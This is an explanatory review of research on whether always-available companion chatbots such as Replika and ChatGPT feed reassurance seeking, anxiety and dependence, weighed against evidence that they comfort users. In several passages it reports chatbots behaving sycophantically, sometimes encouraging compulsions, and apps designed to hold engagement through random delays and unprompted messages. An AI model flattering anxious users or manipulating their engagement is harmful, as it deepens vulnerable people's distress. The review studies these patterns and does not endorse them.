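# Companion chatbots that always respond, and whether they reinforce anxiety and dependence

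## What companion chatbots are, and what anxiety and dependence mean here

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for tasks, whether or not its maker intended this. It has a persona, with a name, character, backstory and manner of speaking. It remembers the user between conversations and replies immediately, at any hour, as often as the user writes. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples, and many people now use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Clinicians and researchers disagree about how companion chatbots affect anxious people and how far they make users dependent.

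In an invented example, a woman sends her manager a curt email in the afternoon and regrets it. At eleven that night she asks her companion chatbot whether she is going to lose her job. It replies that one curt email very rarely costs anyone a job, and that she sounds worn out. She rereads the email and asks again at half past twelve, then a third time at two, and the chatbot answers as quickly and warmly as it did at first. A friend would have been asleep by then, or would have pointed out that they had already discussed this twice. Clinicians call this reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking to hear that a feared thing is not so, more often than new information would justify. She may well feel calmer five minutes later, but whether she will worry less next month is a separate question, and a study of one may not answer the other.

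### How a companion works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a conversation. The company adds written instructions, usually hidden from the user, that describe who the companion is and how it talks. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model those instructions, some stored notes about the user, the recent conversation and the new message. The model writes a reply from this text and retains nothing afterwards. The companion seems to remember the user because the software saves facts and old messages and includes the relevant ones in the text it gives the model later.

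This means that nothing in the system tires, so the third answer can be as warm as the first. It also means that the text the model receives probably includes the woman's two earlier questions, so a companion could remark on them. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions.

Luka, a San Francisco company, released Replika in 2017, and the app passed 40 million users in 2025. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (May 2025), Replika's users can choose a type of relationship, including paid options such as "partner" and "spouse", and write a backstory that serves as the companion's memories. Such apps typically charged $10 to $20 a month, which might give users more control over a companion's looks, traits or voice. Some companions come with a family history, and some claim to have anxiety or depression. Companions also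 message users first. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to try it, told the magazine that within two minutes the chatbot had sent her a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie.

Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, relies more on its users to create characters. They write a character's description and greeting, refine the character with sample conversations, and publish it for others to talk to. The company stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell assets to Disney, so one of the two standard examples in this literature may not survive in its present form.

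Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), by a psychiatrist and a co-author, distinguishes companions from ordinary chatbots by their names, personalities and memories, and by their being built for a lasting relationship. This definition fits Replika well but current behaviour less well, because users add many of these features themselves. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Of those surveyed, 19% had named their chatbot, 16% had customised its personality, and 28% had told it how to treat them.

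Many users probably never set out to find a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support usually begins as a by-product of another task. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, vents a little, gets a kind reply, and comes back. They cite company reports that put emotional support at roughly 3% of all interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, which is still a large number of interactions.

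### How many people use them

Published figures for American adults range from 4% to more than half, mostly because the surveys differed in what they asked and whom they counted.

Estimates of chatbot use are lowest when surveys ask specifically about companionship. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. The Next Web (2026) gives that smaller share as 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

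The May 2026 Elon survey classified 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", but its definition included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for amusement, personal advice, role-play or company when lonely. Only 31% of that group, or about 8% of internet-using adults, considered their chatbot a friend. Another 15% said the relationship was more complicated.

Other surveys count only people who already use AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half. The gap with Pew's result is smaller than it looks because, according to The Next Web, 51% of US adults do not use chatbots at all, so Pew's one in ten adults is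 about one in five chatbot users. In Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% of 507 adults said in December 2025 that they used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, which is harder to reconcile with Pew's figure. Pew's sample was ten times as large, so its figure seems safer to rely on.

Use is more common among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). These users were lonelier on average, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to companion use or the reverse. The evidence on younger children is too coarse to be of much use here. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*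 (2026) covers Americans aged 9 to 12, but its headline figure combines chatbots and companions, so it would include children who had only used a chatbot for schoolwork.

Worldwide totals are rougher still. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that some companion apps have tens of millions of active users. Scientific American put downloads at more than 500 million in May 2025, while Psychiatric Times put them at more than 250 million in March 2026.

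### The parts of responsiveness

A companion chatbot is maximally responsive when it answers immediately, at any hour, any number of times, on the user's terms, without tiring or refusing. A designer could change these properties separately.

Availability means that people can reach the companion at any hour. Shi and colleagues note that when people most want support, such as late at night or just after a quarrel, nobody else is often free. Companions are also fast, normally answering in seconds, although Scientific American reports that some apps insert a random delay because unpredictable rewards hold people's attention better than regular ones.

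Patience means answering the same question again. One respondent in the Elon survey praised AI as "endlessly patient and always polite". Agreement means tending to take the user's side. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In the Elon survey, 35% of respondents said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

Personalisation is everything that fits the companion to one user, including its persona and memory. Initiative is what the companion does unasked, such as sending the message Boine received. A companion is also relationship-seeking if its behaviour invites a personal bond, for example by professing attachment or saying it wants to talk again. In the Elon survey, 27% said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking.

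The woman with the email shows why it matters which of these is responsible. Her companion was not sycophantic, because people rarely lose their jobs over one curt email, and a sensible friend would have told her so. If the third answer harmed her, it was because the companion was patient and always available, and a model trained not to flatter would have replied in much the same way. A company could also build a companion that is available all night but declines to answer the same worry a third time.

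Experiments seldom vary more than one or two of these properties, and some vary none. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues describe, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers varied the topic of conversation, but the chatbot was equally available and patient for everyone. The outcome they highlight is whether people would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI, which is not a measure of anxiety or loneliness.

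In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all regular chatbot users, how 15 aspects of chatbot design affected their use. Only the way the chatbot validated or supported their thoughts and feelings clearly separated those who felt dependent on chatbots from those who did not. This result is suggestive at best, because it relies on people's own impressions of what drew them in, mostly about general assistants.

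### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who ask whether companion chatbots are harmful have measured at least five different things. Most have studied loneliness or dependence, and few have studied anxiety.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Range | How to read a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary anxiety | The "state" half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, 20 statements about how one feels right now; or a single rating | 20 to 80; often 0 to 100 for a single rating | Higher means more anxious at that moment |
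| Anxiety disorder | GAD-7, seven questions about the past two weeks | 0 to 21 | 5, 10 and 15 mark mild, moderate and severe symptoms; 10 or more usually calls for a fuller assessment |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items in its full form | 20 to 80 | Higher means lonelier; no agreed clinical threshold |
| Emotional dependence | Several competing questionnaires | Varies | No agreed threshold |
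| Heavy use | Company logs, or users' own estimates | Minutes, messages or days | An amount of use, which may or may not be a problem |

The kinds of anxiety in the first two rows can move in opposite directions. A soothing reply at two in the morning may lower momentary anxiety within minutes. An anxiety disorder is a pattern over months, which a clinician diagnoses by interview. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder, for instance, requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months. The GAD-7, a screening questionnaire, falls between the two. People rate how often they have had seven problems, such as being unable to stop worrying, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Someone who answers "several days" to every question scores 7, which is mild, and one terrible night hardly affects the score. None of the questions covers reassurance seeking, so a person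 could come to depend on a companion for nightly reassurance without their score changing.

Loneliness overlaps with anxiety but can't be used as a measure of it. The UCLA scale measures how often people feel left out or short of companionship, so someone with a close family and many friends can score low and still lie awake worrying. Many studies use short forms of three or eight items, each with its own score range, so raw scores from different papers often can't be compared directly.

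Emotional dependence is the hardest of the five to define. Here it means relying on the chatbot to manage feelings, with distress or loss of control when it is unavailable. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition that includes craving, submission and self-deception. They cite an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of its users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. With the user base that Bengio and colleagues assume, that is roughly a million people. But attachment is not the same as dependence. Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, dozens of its users told the researcher Jaime Banks about their grief, but people also grieve for friends without having been unhealthily dependent on them.

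The questionnaires may also fail to measure what users mean by "dependent". In the study by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 participants agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but this group still scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. On the item "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", the typical answer was the lowest possible, both in this group and among everyone else. One explanation is that the scales, which come from addiction research, don't measure a milder everyday reliance. Another is that the 74 were mostly talking about coursework and convenience, since only five of them used chatbots for anything like companionship. Some of them do sound like the woman with the email. One person felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another used it to double-check things for reassurance.

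Heavy use is the easiest outcome to measure and probably the easiest to read too much into. In a survey of 404 regular companion users that Scientific American describes, 15% logged on daily and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. Milton and colleagues found that session length did not distinguish people who felt dependent from the rest, but frequency did. Those who felt dependent used companions several times a day, and the others several times a week. Reassurance seeking would probably also show up in how often people log on rather than how long they stay. Three questions in one night might add up to four minutes of use, and researchers who counted only minutes would classify the woman as a light user.

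### Four positions

Some clinicians hold that a companion chatbot that never declines to reassure keeps anxiety going, because each answer brings relief that teaches the user to ask again, and no outside view interrupts the habit. Others hold that it comforts people who have little else, often at hours when no one is awake to help them. A third group suspects that the distress comes first, and that anxious and lonely people use chatbots more. A fourth view is that responsiveness itself is mostly harmless and the trouble comes from engagement optimisation, which means training or designing a product to raise measures such as session length, return visits or ratings.

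## The case that constant reassurance keeps anxiety going

Clinicians who treat anxiety distrusted reassurance long before chatbots offered it. They object to how quickly and how often people can get it, even when the advice is good. Most of the evidence concerns people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or health anxiety. People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve the distress (compulsions). People with health anxiety take everyday bodily sensations as signs of serious illness. The argument is less certain for people with milder worries.

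### The reassurance cycle

The cycle begins when someone perceives a threat. The woman remembers her curt email and becomes convinced she will lose her job. She asks her companion for reassurance, it answers, and she feels better. Because asking took away an unpleasant feeling, she is more likely to ask again the next time the thought comes. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement.

Then her certainty fades. The companion told her that one curt email very rarely costs anyone a job, which is true, but hers could be the exception. She may have described the email too kindly, or her manager may be stricter than most. Some people can hardly bear even that small doubt, which researchers call intolerance of uncertainty. Gu, Gu and colleagues (2020) explain in *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* that people with high intolerance of uncertainty find a possible bad event unacceptable however unlikely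 it is, so a better estimate of the odds does little to reassure them. In one study they review, intolerance of uncertainty was strongly related to worry, moderately to obsessions and compulsions, and only weakly to panic. Other studies found its closest link with OCD. Either way, the cycle should matter more to people with worries or obsessions than to people with panic attacks.

In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. Sixteen of the 20 sought it every day. Both groups said the relief was short-lived. One woman with health anxiety described leaving her doctor's consulting room relieved and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked.

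All ten people with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. The cycle, in which relief trains people to ask again, doesn't easily explain why the other half kept asking. They may have felt relief just often enough to continue, or they may have asked mainly to prevent a disaster, a motive that six people in each group described.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis also distinguish reassurance from support. Someone seeking reassurance wants to feel more certain that no harm will come, while someone seeking support wants help bearing the distress. The clinicians object only to reassurance, but the two are hard to distinguish in practice. The companion's first reply to the woman reassured her but also offered some support by telling her that she sounded worn out. Seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not recall seeking support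 for it, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance.

### What reassurance stops people from learning

Psychologists class reassurance seeking as a safety behaviour, meaning something a person does to prevent a feared event or to feel protected from it. Other examples are checking a lock repeatedly and always sitting near the exit. In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear without their safety behaviours. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) gives the current account of why this works. The patient predicts a disaster, it does not come, and the mismatch creates a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear. This requires the patient to stay uncertain long enough to see whether the disaster happens.

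Patients can learn from this that the feared event was not going to happen anyway. If the woman does not ask her companion, she goes to bed expecting dismissal, and her prediction plainly fails when her manager greets her as usual in the morning. If she asks three times during the night, she may arrive at work no longer expecting dismissal, and she learns little from an ordinary greeting. It would be worse if the companion had also helped her write an apology at two in the morning, because she could then credit the apology with saving her job.

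Patients can also learn that they can cope with not knowing. If the woman lies awake worrying, sleeps badly and still gets through a ten o'clock meeting, she has some evidence of this. If her doubt never lasts more than a few minutes, she may conclude instead that she got through the night because her companion was there.

Reassurance probably interferes more with learning to cope than with learning how the event turns out. The woman will find out whether she still has a job whatever she does at night, but she could go for years without learning that she can bear an evening of doubt. Waiting never settles some fears, such as an obsessive fear of being a bad person, so people who have them can only learn to live with not knowing.

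### Evidence from human reassurance

The idea that reassurance maintains anxiety goes back at least to *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance* (1986), in which Salkovskis and Warwick proposed that people with severe health worries prolong those worries by seeking reassurance and checking their bodies. They tracked the short- and long-term effects of medical reassurance in two single-case experiments, measuring each patient repeatedly. The results fitted their model, and a treatment designed to eliminate reassurance worked quickly. Two cases can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

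In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) followed 95 people in remission from breast or testicular cancer. They recorded two consultations with each patient and counted the doctors' reassuring remarks. They measured momentary anxiety with the state half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory before the first consultation, immediately afterwards, a week later and before the next consultation. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of consultations. Anxiety fell after the first consultation but had returned to its starting level by the second.

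Among the patients who were most anxious at the start, those who heard more unprompted reassurance, such as a doctor remarking that they looked well, tended to be more anxious by the next appointment than those who heard less.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The first and last readings both came just before an appointment, when people in remission have good reason to be nervous, so anxiety could have returned even if the reassurance had worked well in between. Also, nobody assigned reassurance at random. Doctors did not give more unprompted reassurance to patients who scored as more anxious, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but they may have been responding to something the questionnaires did not capture.

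A better test is to reduce the reassurance and see whether the anxiety falls. Researchers have done something close to this with the parents of anxious children. These parents often provide accommodation, which is help that lets an anxious person avoid distress, such as answering the same question many times or staying at home with a child who is afraid to be alone. A programme called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) trains parents to do this less, and its therapists do not treat the child.

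The protocol for a Dutch trial, *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, describes the programme as 12 weekly one-hour sessions. Parents learn to acknowledge the child's fear while expressing confidence that the child can cope with it. They then choose one accommodation to change, tell the child about the plan in a letter, and keep to that change before moving on to the next.

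Eli Lebowitz and colleagues at the Yale Child Study Center compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard psychological treatment, which usually includes exposure. According to NIH's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, they randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with a diagnosed anxiety disorder either to receive CBT or to have their parents attend SPACE. The trial used a noninferiority design, testing whether SPACE was not meaningfully worse than CBT.

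Medical Xpress (2020) reports that about 60% of the children in each group no longer met the criteria for any anxiety disorder after treatment. The evaluators did not know which treatment each child had received. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE, according to Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder*.

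The SPACE trial is the strongest evidence in the clinicians' favour, but it measured anxiety disorders rather than loneliness or dependence. Since the therapists in the SPACE group worked only with parents, any benefit to the children must have come through what the parents did differently. But the trial had no untreated group, so some of the 60% who recovered might have done so anyway. Parents also learned to respond more supportively, and accommodation covers much more than reassurance, so the result does not isolate the effect of answering fewer questions. Nor does it show that a parent should simply stop answering, and it is even weaker evidence that a chatbot should.

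Refusing reassurance can also cause distress. The people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said they became more fearful when they could not get reassurance, and some of those with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most either kept asking until they got an answer or found someone else to ask. *Treatment of Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, a separate paper by Halldorsson and Salkovskis on one older adult, questions the usual advice to ban reassurance outright and tests a treatment that helps the person seek support instead.

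### Extending the argument to chatbots

Relatives and friends limit the cycle of reassurance without meaning to, because they get tired, annoyed or busy. A chatbot that always responds doesn't impose this limit, which is the main reason some clinicians expect it to do more harm than an indulgent parent.

Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude proposed a model in npj Digital Medicine in 2026 of how general-purpose chatbots could perpetuate both OCD and anxiety disorders. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, explained the reasoning in an interview with Hepburn, in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* Someone who doubts whether they turned off the stove may ask their partner three or four times, but eventually the partner stops answering and asking becomes embarrassing. A chatbot keeps answering, and the person feels no embarrassment about asking again. The relief is immediate but does not last,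 and the next time the doubt comes, only an equally quick answer will calm it.

Aboujaoude also described a patient who often travels for business and used to spend three or four hours planning each trip, looking for the best possible route. Since he began using chatbots, planning has taken 10 to 12 hours. This is perfectionism rather than reassurance seeking, but it persists for a similar reason. A chatbot will always look for another improvement, while a travel agent or colleague would not.

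Aboujaoude thinks such effects are far more widespread than the suicides and psychoses that have drawn most attention, and that chatbots may be causing anxiety in some people who had none before. The evidence for either claim is thin. Aboujaoude told Hepburn that more than 70% of the general population goes to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, whereas Pew found that one in ten American adults does. A psychiatrist in an anxiety clinic also sees the people for whom things went wrong, and cannot easily count those who asked a chatbot for reassurance once and felt better.

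Zaboski and colleagues offer a more detailed version, written for OCD and related disorders. Their central idea is "therapeutic friction", by which they mean the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person needs in order to learn. How much friction someone meets depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, what it costs to get, and how often the person can get it before the source declines. They suggest three ways in which chatbots could wear friction away:

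- **Exaggerated certainty.** A relative answers once or twice, often with some hesitation. A chatbot answers fluently, and the user can rephrase the question until the reply fits the doubt exactly.
- **Sycophancy.** Asked whether someone could have caught HIV from a door handle, a chatbot may go along with the fear and list unlikely ways in which it could happen. This would strengthen the prediction that a therapist would want the patient to test.
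- **Accommodation without limits.** A relative can notice the pattern, refuse, or join in the treatment. A chatbot does not reliably recognise that its reassurance may be part of the disorder.

The claim about certainty seems the most doubtful of these. In the 2017 interviews, people with OCD listened closely to whoever was reassuring them, and some watched that person's face for signs of honesty, which they could not do with a text chatbot. In 2024, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues interviewed 24 adults with OCD for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The participants valued clinicians' reassurance and felt that AI could not replicate it. Chatbots have improved since then, but some users may still find a chatbot's reassurance less convincing than a person's. They might then feel less relief and lose interest, or they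 might ask more often.

Zaboski and colleagues think a human who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage as an AI, but they do not think a person would be better off if nobody ever answered. They expect the effect of constant reassurance to be strongest in OCD and much weaker in hair-pulling and skin-picking disorders, where relief comes mostly from the act itself.

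To test these ideas, they propose comparing how soon people want reassurance again after getting it from a chatbot and after getting it from a person. If the interval is the same or longer with the chatbot, their prediction fails. They also propose keeping the source constant and varying the replies, so that some are hedged, delayed or limited in number.

According to a paper published in September 2026, no study had yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. Tests of how chatbots reply to anxious users and trials lasting several weeks address other parts of the argument. For now, the claim that companion chatbots keep anxiety going is an inference from how reassurance from people affects anxiety, supported by clinicians' observations of their patients.

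In *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026) argue more boldly that the more easily AI soothes anxiety, the more it sustains the need for soothing. They acknowledge that the article is an opinion piece, and it adds no new data. As support, they cite research linking frequent use of calming or distracting phone apps to higher baseline anxiety. But anxious people have more reason to download a calming app, so this link would appear even if the apps had no effect. Anish and colleagues limit their claim to frequent use with little reflection, and accept that older adults who use a companion for company may benefit.

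### What users and patients describe

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) contains the fullest collection of users' accounts. Barkhuff searched a popular Reddit forum about OCD for posts that mentioned "AI" or "ChatGPT" and analysed the first 100 that qualified, most of them from 2025. Of these, 35 described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it would destroy the world, 31 described compulsions that involved using it, and 38 were more general. A few posts fell into more than one group. The compulsions were seeking reassurance, confessing, and asking the chatbot to make decisions.

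Several posts closely match the clinicians' account. One person now sent their worries to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and joked that the friends probably thought the anxiety had improved. Another had also found reassurance on Google, but said that ChatGPT addressed the specifics and that stopping felt like fighting an addiction. A third had become more anxious since turning to ChatGPT for reassurance and wondered whether it was the cause.

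Most posts were negative about AI, but some were positive. One person, who expected other members to disapprove, said that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of an OCD spiral. Another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, though they had since begun to panic about who might read the conversations. Clinicians would reply that relief is an expected part of the cycle, and that these people can't tell from their own experience whether the reassurance is making them worse. Clinicians may be right, but the reply is convenient because they can count good reports as support for the theory as readily as bad ones. Only measurements over time could show whether the reassurance is helping these people or making them worse.

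The chatbots did not all behave alike. One person in the middle of an OCD loop found that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions and kept refusing to. Another said that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. Chatbots therefore commonly give endless reassurance, but not always.

Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD, but the posts don't support a conclusion that strong. People who are struggling are more likely to post on such a forum, one researcher did all the coding, and nobody checked the diagnoses or measured anxiety. Many of the posts are also about using ChatGPT as a tool rather than as a companion. In one exception, someone who thought of a Character.AI character as a friend began to worry about having hurt its feelings. A persona may give an anxious person something new to worry about, which is a separate problem from the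 reassurance cycle.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) is a case report on "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. Over the next two years she started asking it whether her messages sounded aggressive, what a boyfriend had meant by a text, and whether she and an ex would get back together. When she asked it to predict the outcome of her graduate school applications, the answers made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

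Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT to be blunt. She then asked it whether it was just saying that. Trying to remove the flattery gave her one more thing to seek reassurance about, which suggests that a franker chatbot would not have been enough for her.

Armstrong argues that there was "no stopping point", because Hailey was using ChatGPT in place of friends or a therapist, who would have noticed the pattern or grown tired of it. But Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used AI. She also turned to ChatGPT several times a day when life was uncertain and could go for days without it when life was calm, as one would expect if her distress were driving her use. Armstrong used no standard questionnaires and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the problem. The change Hailey reported was a loss of confidence in her own judgement, and it is unclear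 whether her anxiety disorder got worse.

### A worked example

An invented calculation shows why clinicians put so much weight on someone declining to answer. Let *u* be the strength of a person's urge to ask for reassurance when a worry strikes, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible), and suppose it starts at 0.2. Each time asking brings relief, the urge moves 20% of the way towards 1, to *u* + 0.2(1 − *u*), and each time it doesn't, the urge moves 20% of the way towards 0, to 0.8*u*.

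The person asks five times. A companion chatbot answers every time, while a friend answers twice and then declines three times.

| After asking | Companion | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Twice | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Three times | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Four times | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Five times | 0.74 | 0.25 |

After two answers, the companion and the friend have had the same effect. By the fifth, the person's urge to ask the companion is about three times their urge to ask the friend, even though the friend's answers were no better. The figures of 0.2 and 20% are made up, and other values would give a larger or smaller gap.

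The calculation assumes that a refusal ends the matter, but the 2017 interviews suggest that it often doesn't. If the friend gives in at the sixth request, the urge to ask goes back up to 0.40. If the person turns to someone else after the first refusal, the friend may achieve very little by refusing.

A more serious objection comes from learning experiments, in which animals rewarded only some of the time usually keep trying for longer once the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The rule above does not account for this, because under it a person who gets relief only some of the time always ends up with a weaker urge than one who gets it every time. A friend who usually declines but sometimes relents could therefore leave a habit that is weaker at first but harder to break. By the same reasoning, people might find it fairly easy to give up a companion that had always answered,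 once it stopped answering.

Anish and colleagues compare some reassurance from AI to variable-ratio reward, which arrives after an unpredictable number of attempts, as on a slot machine. Because a companion chatbot always answers, the comparison fits better if the reward is relief rather than the answer. A person may get a reply every time but feel relieved by only some of them, and so keep rephrasing the question, hoping the next reply will help. A chatbot that refuses unpredictably, as mixed reports on Reddit suggest some do, could have the same effect.

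## The case that a responsive companion relieves distress

Many users, companion makers and some psychologists see little wrong with the three questions the woman asked about her email, because she was frightened, nobody she knew was awake, and she got a kind answer each time. They expect people who can count on comfort to need less of it eventually, whereas clinicians who worry about the reassurance cycle expect those people to need more.

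Companies make the strongest claims that responsive companions relieve distress. Replika's App Store page promised that the chatbot was "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) quote this line in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They began their research after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that lonely people used the app and felt less lonely as a result. They don't believe that chatbots care about anyone, but they think the impression of empathy may be enough to help.

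In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School makes a more modest case. He accepts that people may reasonably fear companions will turn users into shut-ins, but he thinks society is doing so badly on loneliness that it should keep an open mind about any tool that helps at all.

### Why users value companions

Users tend to say they like the same properties that alarm some clinicians. For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Users of both chatbots liked humanlike qualities, such as personalised replies, as well as qualities that no person has, including constant availability and endless tolerance.

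Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar reasons in Reddit discussions. People valued being anonymous, not being judged, and not burdening anyone. Some used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. Someone who worries about being a burden may never ask a friend for support. For some users, the realistic alternative to a companion is to tell nobody, rather than to ask the friend in the clinicians' comparison, who answers twice and then declines.

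The Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano (2024), *Chatbots as Social Companions*, described even larger benefits. A woman with complex post-traumatic stress disorder said she felt no pressure because Replika "does not count 'relationship transactions'". Another user thought that caring for their Replika had probably prevented their suicide twice. A third, who used the app while recovering from surgery, said the companion always accepted them but sometimes corrected them. One person, however, said that time with the chatbot reminded them of what they missed about human contact and made them truly sad.

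Guingrich and Graziano also compared 70 regular Replika users, recruited through a Reddit forum, with 120 people who did not use it. Each person took one survey in early 2023. Users rated how their relationship with the chatbot had affected them, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and non-users rated how they thought such a relationship would affect them. Users' ratings averaged 5.2 for social interactions, 4.8 for relationships with family and friends, and 5.6 for self-esteem, compared with 3.9, 3.8 and 4.2 among non-users. These gaps are large, at about one standard deviation.

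The gaps are weak evidence of what Replika does to people, though, because one group was reporting experience and the other was guessing. People who had tried Replika and disliked it were unlikely to be on the forum, which may also explain why those who had used it longest were slightly more positive. The survey also did not measure anxiety or loneliness. It does show that most regular users did not feel harmed, and that outsiders' intuitions are a poor guide to how users feel. Even the users were close to neutral about dependence, averaging 3.9 when asked whether it would be good or bad to depend on their chatbot a lot.

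### Attachment theory and the dependency paradox

The theoretical case comes from attachment research, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby began by studying the bond between infants and their caregivers. *Attachment to mothers and fathers during middle childhood* describes how a child who feels protected uses the parent as a "secure base" from which to explore, while a child under stress stops exploring and returns to the parent as a "safe haven". The best predictor of a good bond is the parent's sensitivity, the ability to read the child's signals correctly and respond to them promptly and appropriately.

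Researchers later applied these ideas to adult couples by studying perceived partner responsiveness, which *Mind the Gap* describes as the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about the most important parts of oneself. People who feel this about their partners tend to have more positive emotions and a stronger sense of meaning in life. This feeling is different from always getting an immediate reply. A wife may feel thoroughly understood by a husband who takes four hours to answer her text, and a chatbot's reply can miss the point even if it arrives in two seconds.

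In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney tested the prediction that people are more independent when their partners accept being depended on. If dependable comfort made people helpless, those with the most accepting partners should be the least independent. In two studies of couples, Feeney measured how well each person accepted their partner's dependence when the partner needed support, for example by responding sensitively to signs of distress. She used the couples' own reports and observed them interacting in a laboratory. She then looked at how independently the other partner behaved.

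*The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about this research, describes one of the laboratory tasks. One partner worked alone on difficult puzzles while receiving instant messages that seemed to come from the other. An experimenter actually sent the messages, which contained hints, advice and sometimes whole solutions. People whose partners were more accepting of dependence solved more puzzles by themselves and were more likely to reject the help. Feeney also followed couples for six months and found that people with accepting partners were more likely to have achieved a personal goal they had set out to reach on their own.

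This result is evidence against the view that comfort always leads to dependence. But Feeney could not assign people to accepting partners, and independent people may make their partners more accepting, because it is easy to be generous to someone who rarely asks for anything. The six-month follow-up only partly addresses this, since people who were independent at the start would probably still be independent at the end.

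The puzzle task also differs from the woman's situation in one important respect. She was afraid, and she asked her companion for the answers it gave her. Turning down a hint for a puzzle one expects to solve is much easier than leaving a frightening question unasked at two in the morning.

Later work by Feeney and others suggests that people benefit from support for their independence as well as from comfort. In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) studied attachment anxiety, which is worry about whether a partner will be there when needed, not an anxiety disorder. Reassurance was associated with lower attachment anxiety at the time. Over a longer period, it fell when partners supported both dependence and independence.

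Supporters of this position can therefore accept the SPACE trial's results. Parents in that trial learned to accommodate their anxious children less while staying warm and predictable, which is close to what an attachment researcher would call a secure base.

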